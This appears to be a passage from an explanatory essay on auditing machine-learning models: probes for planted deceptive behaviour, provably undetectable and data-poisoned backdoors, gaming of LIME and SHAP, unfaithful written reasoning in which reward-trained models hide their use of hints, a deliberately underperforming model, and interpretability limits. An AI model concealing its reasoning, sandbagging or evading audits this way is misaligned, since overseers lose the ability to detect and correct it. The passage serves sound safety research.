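Anthropic cautioned that a behaviour researchers plant may be easier for a probe to find than one that arises naturally. The planted behaviour was easy to detect even without a trained probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3 per cent, because the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the behaviour dominated the model's activations on coding questions. Anthropic said this might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the behaviour.

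*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection. It compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the original models. An automated investigator could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the differences in activations, even on unrelated text, and did much better than investigators with only black-box access. But ordinary training would probably leave much weaker traces, because it mixes many kinds of data and objectives.

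A model that learns to deceive because training rewards deception is closer to the natural case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined one that answered falsely in every trial of this kind. Probes fitted only to contexts in which the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, so they ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts ranked the answers perfectly, which shows that the information was still in the model. Finding it took examples of the model deceiving, which an auditor may not have.

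Other work suggests that a probe for one kind of deception may miss another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. A single general-purpose probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals. Its main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but all four types of probe scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. Asking the models whether they had been truthful gave the same median as the main probe. An activation oracle, another method that reads a model's activations, had a median of 0.94.

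### When full inspection fails

We have assumed so far that a hidden behaviour leaves some trace in the model's internals, but a sufficiently skilled adversary may be able to prevent that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the source of the earlier example of a bank with a dishonest supplier, proves two results about what such a supplier could hide.

If secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient black-box test can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. This result holds even if the tester can query both models, which the bank could not do. Further training may not remove the backdoor.

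The other result covers full white-box access but applies to a much narrower set of models. These are models trained with random Fourier features, a method that randomly transforms the inputs and learns how to weight the results, and a similar kind of network with one hidden layer. Even with all the weights and the training data, a tester cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model of either type from a clean one. The proof for the first type assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the second assumes that faint structure in random data is hard to find. This result doesn't cover the deep networks behind current language models. Both results concern deliberate sabotage, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces hidden behaviour by accident.

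But there is a limit to how well an attacker can hide some backdoors. Many backdoors, including those in the sleeper agents, get into a model through poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers cases in which the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on those data. It proves that if training can teach the model this rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

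Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern. When the secret rule was learnable, the models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders did so with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was hard to learn, both scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem concerns reconstructing the rule from such examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists, so it is little help to an auditor who has never seen the trigger.

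The bank can still ask for evidence about how the supplier trained the model. The white-box backdoors depend on the supplier controlling the random numbers used in training, so the bank could provide those numbers itself or require proof that the supplier generated them honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* discusses both options but warns that they suit a supplier who only provides computing power and runs an agreed procedure. They are much harder to apply when the bank is also paying for the supplier's expertise in designing the model.

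## Do explanations produced after a decision show how the model reached it?

The bank could also run its network through an explanation tool, which would list the inputs that counted most for or against each applicant. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, can work on almost any model without access to its internals. But they describe how the output relates to the inputs, and the same description can fit models that work very differently.

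### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. To explain why a classifier put a document in a category, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If deleting a word usually lowers the predicted probability by 0.2, that word gets a coefficient of about 0.2. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

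In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the original model, the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, *π*(*z*) weights each copy by its closeness to the original input, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. They acknowledged that no linear model will be faithful if the original model is highly non-linear even for inputs close to the one being explained. Users can check for this by measuring how well LIME's linear model reproduces the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

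### Shapley values: dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP. The players are the model's *n* inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. Let *v*(*S*) be the output one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set *S*. The credit for input *i* is

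*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time in a random order, noting how much the expected output changes when input *i* appears, and averaging over all orders. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so in practice SHAP usually has to approximate.

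Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula satisfies three reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the credits add up to the payoff and that an input's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes *v* as given, but the expected output when some inputs are unknown can be defined in more than one way.

One of the bank's two programmers refused applicants for missed payments, and the other refused them for a new credit file. Input 1 is 1 if the applicant missed three payments, and input 2 is 1 if the file is new. The two inputs are always equal in the bank's data, and we suppose that each is 1 for half the applicants. The first programmer's model reads only input 1 and outputs 1 for a refusal. This applicant has a 1 on both inputs, so the model refuses her. Her output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5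 to divide between the two inputs.

The conditional version of *v* averages the model's output over applicants who share the known values. An applicant with a new file must also have missed three payments, so the expected output is 1. The interventional version fixes the known inputs and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any link between the known inputs and the rest. Fixing the file as new then doesn't change the probability of missed payments, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

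| Inputs known | *v*, conditional | *v*, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each of the two possible orders has a weight of one half:

Conditional: *φ*₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and *φ*₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Interventional: *φ*₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and *φ*₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

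The conditional version gives half the credit to an input that the model never reads. It would also give 0.25 to each input for the second programmer's model, so it does not distinguish the two rules. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used this example to argue for the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional version but approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues therefore preferred the approximation to the definition.

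The interventional version also has a drawback. To separate the two rules, it has to run the model on an applicant with a new file and no missed payments, and the data contain no such applicant. A written rule still gives a sensible answer in this case, but training may have done nothing to determine a network's answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious difficulty, along with the conditional version's need for a second model of how the inputs are related.

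*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues instead that each version suits some purposes. An auditor who worries that a lender's inputs stand in for race might want race to receive credit even though it isn't one of the model's inputs, while an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses would not. As *Null importance* (2026) points out, a credit of zero means little until the reader knows which version produced it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

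### Explanations that barely depend on the model

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. People tend to trust a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether that trust was justified. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until the network had lost everything it had learned, and looked at the map again.

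Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same as the model's layers were randomised. Maps from GradCAM and from the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, did change. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. Its map still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the map's positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones.

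In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still produced plausible maps of handwritten digits. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. The original experiment still shows that a map can look convincing without containing information about the model, so maps should not be judged by eye, but it does not prove that the method is useless everywhere.

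A dishonest developer can exploit a related weakness in LIME and SHAP, which both test the model with artificial inputs, many of which no real applicant would submit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a discriminatory model could receive innocuous explanations. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes the result as gaming SHAP so that harmless features get the credit for decisions based on sensitive ones. The problem is the same as with a model that detects when it is being tested, except that here the explanation tool runs the test.

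### Disagreement between methods and between models

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted for or against the denial.

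Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and had only seven features. Even so, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same positions. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

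Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may define importance differently, as the two versions of Shapley values do. Someone who has to act on an explanation must still choose between them. In a separate study of how people resolve such conflicts, 86 per cent of responses showed that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A lender that is free to choose the method can also pick the explanation it prefers.

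Explanations can also change when the lender retrains the model, even if the explanation method stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that rankings of features by their overall importance in a model were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and either can rank first depending on the random seed.

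They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can avoid this when features are interchangeable enough. If two equally good models rely on the two features in opposite orders, a ranking must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. The only solution is to leave the order open, which Caraker and colleagues do by averaging over 25 or more models and reporting a tie.

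When explanations change after a model is retrained, the cause seems to be the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found more than a defect in the explanations. If retraining changes what the model relies on, a faithful explanation should change too. But a bank that tells its regulator "our model relies mainly on income" may be describing something true only of the model trained with one particular random seed.

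### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, using an attribution to infer how changing an input would change the decision can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference. For example, if an attribution shows that income counted against an applicant, she may conclude that a higher income would have helped.

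The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone.

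Suppose a model with one input gives an applicant a 60 per cent chance of approval, and its average output over the baseline is 50 per cent. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference, so the input gets a credit of 0.1. A second model with the same two figures would also give the input a credit of 0.1, even if raising the input from her current value lowered its output and raised the first model's. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether a small increase would help her, because the attribution depends on how the model treats people whose inputs are far from hers.

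Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart, provided the class of models is rich enough to include certain simple functions made of straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks are. They treat the user's inference as a statistical test and prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Flipping a coin without examining the model scores 0.5 on both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to be more accurate than random guessing.

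This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like those used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and to detect whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tests. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

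They recommend the much simpler method of changing the input and running the model again. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off a card would help, the lender can enter the lower balance and look at the output. This is a behavioural test and doesn't require a theory of importance.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can help overseers detect a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but fails elsewhere. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know what the explanations should reveal. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as relying on the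 shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time.

When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions could pick out a visible shortcut such as the tag, but they were less effective for a blurred background. They also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. When the researchers compared explanations of X-rays without the tag, they could not conclusively tell the faulty models from the sound ones.

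They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants were warned that it might rely on a shortcut. None of the three types of explanation helped the unwarned participants. The only type that helped the warned participants was a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible shortcuts.

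Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain information about a model's faults even if people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that learned to tell explanations of faulty models from those of sound ones. On simple images of shapes, it was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with saliency maps and 80 to 89 per cent with lists of influential training examples, against 50 per cent by chance. But for each shortcut, the classifier had learned from 70 models known to have it and 70 known not to, a collection that an overseer facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

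### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike LIME and SHAP explanations, this text can influence the answer. It also reads more like an account of how the model reached its decision, so readers are more tempted to accept it as one.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so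 brevity does not explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Both named models date from early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out how they used the hint. The researchers still thought written reasoning was worth monitoring, because a model that needs many written steps to carry out a complicated plan is less able to leave them out. An admission in the written reasoning is useful evidence, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence, because the models in this experiment usually didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer.

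In *Telling FIBS*, direct questions did as well as the main probe, but the testers already knew the models' hidden goals. An overseer who relies on such questions has to assume that answers from a model with unknown goals would reveal as much.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped build the points-based loan model described earlier, thinks high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation will sometimes be wrong. If it matches the model in 90 per cent of cases, the person affected cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10 per cent.

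Rudin also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of missed payments, Rudin finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones once analysts have prepared the data carefully. In Rudin's best-known example, a short list of rules predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose formula is secret. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for such a decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

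For loans, this is hard to answer. A lender that chooses the network has to show that the extra accuracy is worth having, and it doesn't know how much there is until it has tried to build a good points model.

The argument is weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing on its own, and nobody has found a short scorecard that can interpret X-rays or answer questions as well as a large network. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people cannot follow even a linear model if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to its output. Rudin points to image classifiers that explain an answer by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. These are easier to check, but a conventional network still computes the similarity. For images and text, the realistic alternatives to a black box may be a much less accurate model or no model.

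### Explanations as leads for engineers

Someone debugging a model can tolerate an unreliable explanation, because it only has to suggest something to test. A false lead wastes an afternoon.

There is fairly good evidence that these explanations can help people spot a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts, but LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57 per cent. A version trained without many of these words scored 89 per cent on the held-out posts and 69 per cent on the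 web pages. Most of the non-experts who saw explanations of both versions chose the second, which did better on the web pages despite its lower test score.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

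These results are compatible with the failure of explanations in the X-ray and dog-breed experiments, because the snow was visible in the pictures, the students knew about machine learning, and anyone can recognise that snow is not part of a wolf. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues advise engineers to use attributions to check a specific, visible suspicion, on images that contain the suspected shortcut. Because attributions can raise false alarms, the engineer should then remove the snow and see whether the prediction changes.

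### Answers for the bank

None of this helps the bank estimate how often its model fails. The bank can tell a refused applicant which inputs a stated method attributes the decision to. It can also rerun the model to find out which changes would have led to approval, and these reruns are more dependable than the attributions. Together they give her true and useful information about the decision, but they don't show the computation that produced it.

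If the bank is worried about how the model will perform in a recession or a new region, an attribution may show that the model relies on something that will soon stop predicting repayment. The bank can then collect data or build a test for that case. But it can't treat a reassuring attribution as proof that the model has no such weakness.

The same limit is more serious for a hidden trigger, because the trigger doesn't affect decisions on ordinary applications and so doesn't appear in explanations of them. A supplier who planted the trigger may also have designed it to escape detection by the explanation tool, so the bank has to examine the network itself.

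## What can researchers establish by examining a model's internals?

With white-box access, the bank can record the value of every unit in its network for every applicant, but these values are no easier to read than the weights. The most widely used methods for interpreting them are probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and circuit tracing. The claims these methods support vary widely in strength, from "this information is present" to "this part of the network causes that behaviour".

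### Probes

To build a probe for applicants' age, a researcher needs the activations from one layer of the bank's network and a label for each applicant, such as whether they are over 60. The probe usually multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results.

Even if a probe works on new applicants, age may not affect the decision. To test this, the researcher can treat the probe's numbers as a direction in activation space, shift an applicant's activations along it towards values typical of older people, and see whether the decision changes. Barez and colleagues suggest this kind of follow-up for a language model that conceals a gender bias.

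Probes can detect only properties that someone has thought to label. They may also detect something correlated with the labelled property instead of the property itself. For example, older people tend to have older credit files, so a probe for age might be detecting the age of the file. A probe that finds nothing may be too weak to detect the property.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they might reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Researchers developed them because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. An autoencoder is a small separate network that takes the activations *h* of one layer and produces a reconstruction *ĥ*:

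*ĥ* = *W*₂ *φ*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

The function *φ* sets low values to zero. The features are the values computed on the way from *h* to *ĥ*. Training rewards a close match between *ĥ* and *h* and penalises having many non-zero features. There are far more features than units in the layer, but only a few are active for any one word.

A second language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Researchers can check the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The result is a short list of labelled features for each input, which is evidence of what the layer represents. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers still have to intervene on it.

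In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect requests from users who intend harm. They trained detectors on the language model Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals) and harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of its key words. The researchers expected autoencoders to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

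The baseline, an ordinary linear probe, was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the reconstruction *ĥ* instead of *h*. This probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

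The autoencoder did help the DeepMind team clean its data. One of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, so the comparison somewhat understates what autoencoders contributed. However, in a parallel case study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also found no consistent improvement from adding autoencoders to other detectors. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

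Later results have mostly added to these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of the known features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons in one type of layer describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, which weakens the original reason for building autoencoders.

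*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. Averaged across layers, their overlap scores correspond to about 11 of the 20 staying the same for an autoencoder on GPT-2, an old and small language model, and 17 or 18 for one on Gemma 2 2B. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the figures fell to about 5 and 14. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21 per cent of the one-word replacements.

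### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention from the start. It requires two inputs, a component to test and a measure of the output. Suppose the bank's network gives a refusal score of 0.8 to an applicant with three missed payments and 0.2 to an otherwise identical applicant with none. A researcher runs the network on the second applicant again, but overwrites one unit with the value it had for the first. If the score rises to 0.65, that unit's value was enough to restore

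(0.65 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 75 per cent

of the difference. This supports a causal claim about that unit for that pair of applicants. By repeating the test on other units and on the connections between them, the researcher can assemble a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

Language models use a well-studied circuit to continue repeated sequences. After the words A B C A B, for example, the model should predict C. The hypothesis is that two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, produce this prediction. An early head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of C also records that the previous word was B. When the model reaches the second B, a later head, called an induction head, finds the position with that record and copies C to the output.

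As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers tested this in small models made only of attention layers. Deleting the induction heads damaged the models' ability to use earlier text, and the researchers confirmed through further analysis that these heads depend on the early ones. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability sharply improves. The principle is the same in larger models, but the mechanism is more complex.

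Patching can mislead, and redundancy is a common reason. If two units carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The result also depends on the replacement value, which might be zero, an average or the value from another input. Testing every connection in a large model takes an enormous number of runs. A faster method estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it can miss interactions between components.

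### Circuit tracing

Even a correct circuit is hard to interpret if its parts are whole layers that do many things at once. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, therefore replaces some layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable network trained to imitate them. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what the layers compute instead of the activations they receive. For a single prompt, the method calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and shows these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph.

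A person then has to prune the graph, group similar features and interpret the result. This can take an experienced analyst about two hours per prompt, according to Birardi (2025), whose paper *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to automate part of the work. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of computation, which Barez and colleagues put at thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

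The resulting graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced one word. Researchers trace it in the replacement network, so they have to test it by intervening in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A newer figure from Barez and colleagues is that a circuit, once found, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. That figure does not measure how often researchers succeed in finding a circuit.

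The success rate was low partly because the original graphs left out how attention heads choose which earlier words to use. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added this information, and the researchers could then confirm some hypotheses they had been unable to check before. Arora and colleagues removed another source of error by tracing circuits through the model's own units instead of a replacement network.

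### Turning an account into a proof

A mechanistic account can also support a guarantee about every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a very small model that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The model has one layer, one attention head and activations of width 32, for a total of about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

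According to Gross and colleagues, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the inputs are 3, 9, 10 and 12, the 12 receives about 90 per cent of the attention. This implies that the order of the numbers should hardly matter. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy was essentially unchanged at 99.93 per cent.

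They then used the account to shorten a proof of the model's accuracy. The longest proof tests the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which requires no understanding of its internals. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so if the model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number.

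| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Check simplified inputs only | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Use the full account of attention | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

A shorter proof guarantees less. But the guarantee holds even if the account of how the model works is wrong, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out. A poor account only weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees for the models that matched the account more closely.

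This worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Real weights never exactly match an explanation of how the model works, and researchers have to assume that the small deviations combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened in a model with one layer, while large language models have dozens.

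### Three accounts of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to judge competing explanations. Their main example was a small network that receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs.

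Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the units instead sort rearrangements into sets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. Wu and colleagues found that both teams had noticed real properties of the units but not explained how the units combine to give the answer. In Wu and colleagues' account, the units track a few points in space that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves. For four objects, these points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. If a network worked exactly this way, it would be so symmetrical that testing one input would be enough to check all 14,400 inputs.

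Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to turn the accounts into proofs. The account based on sets could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, and the proofs took about a third as long as running every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and only this failure led the researchers to inspect those networks and discover that many did not follow their account.

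Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal interventions, and the results did not contradict it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the account could not be true, and the results did not contradict it there either. An intervention can therefore be much better at refuting an account than at confirming that it is complete. Proofs are better at confirming an account than at refuting it, because a strong guarantee is good evidence for the account, but a weak one may mean only that the proof guaranteed less than it could have.

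Most of the later progress has also been on small networks. One of them adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. According to the published account, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for several frequencies *w* and each possible answer *c*, then picks the *c* with the largest total across frequencies, which is the correct sum. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) tested this account against formal criteria. The account left one layer unexplained, which *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained with a formal proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines provable guarantees with automated circuit discovery.

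Ladner and Althoff report the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models, on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They proved limits on how far an autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it represents when words are replaced with synonyms. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with these proofs in mind lowered the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features that the feature would persist after the replacement. Their method handles one layer at a time, because the software that checks the proofs cannot yet handle a whole model. It limits the mismatch between the autoencoder or transcoder and the layer, but does not guarantee what the model will do.

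### "We found no deception circuit"

Even if such proofs worked for large models, someone would have to formally define the property to be proved. "The largest of four numbers" has a formal definition, but nobody has written one for "does not deceive users". An auditor who worries about deception therefore has to search for a circuit that produces it. If the auditor doesn't find one, how much that shows depends on how much the search covered.

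Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. To see how little the search achieves, suppose that the auditor began with a 10 per cent suspicion that the model contains such a circuit. Suppose also that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. After the search, the probability that it exists is

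(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2 per cent

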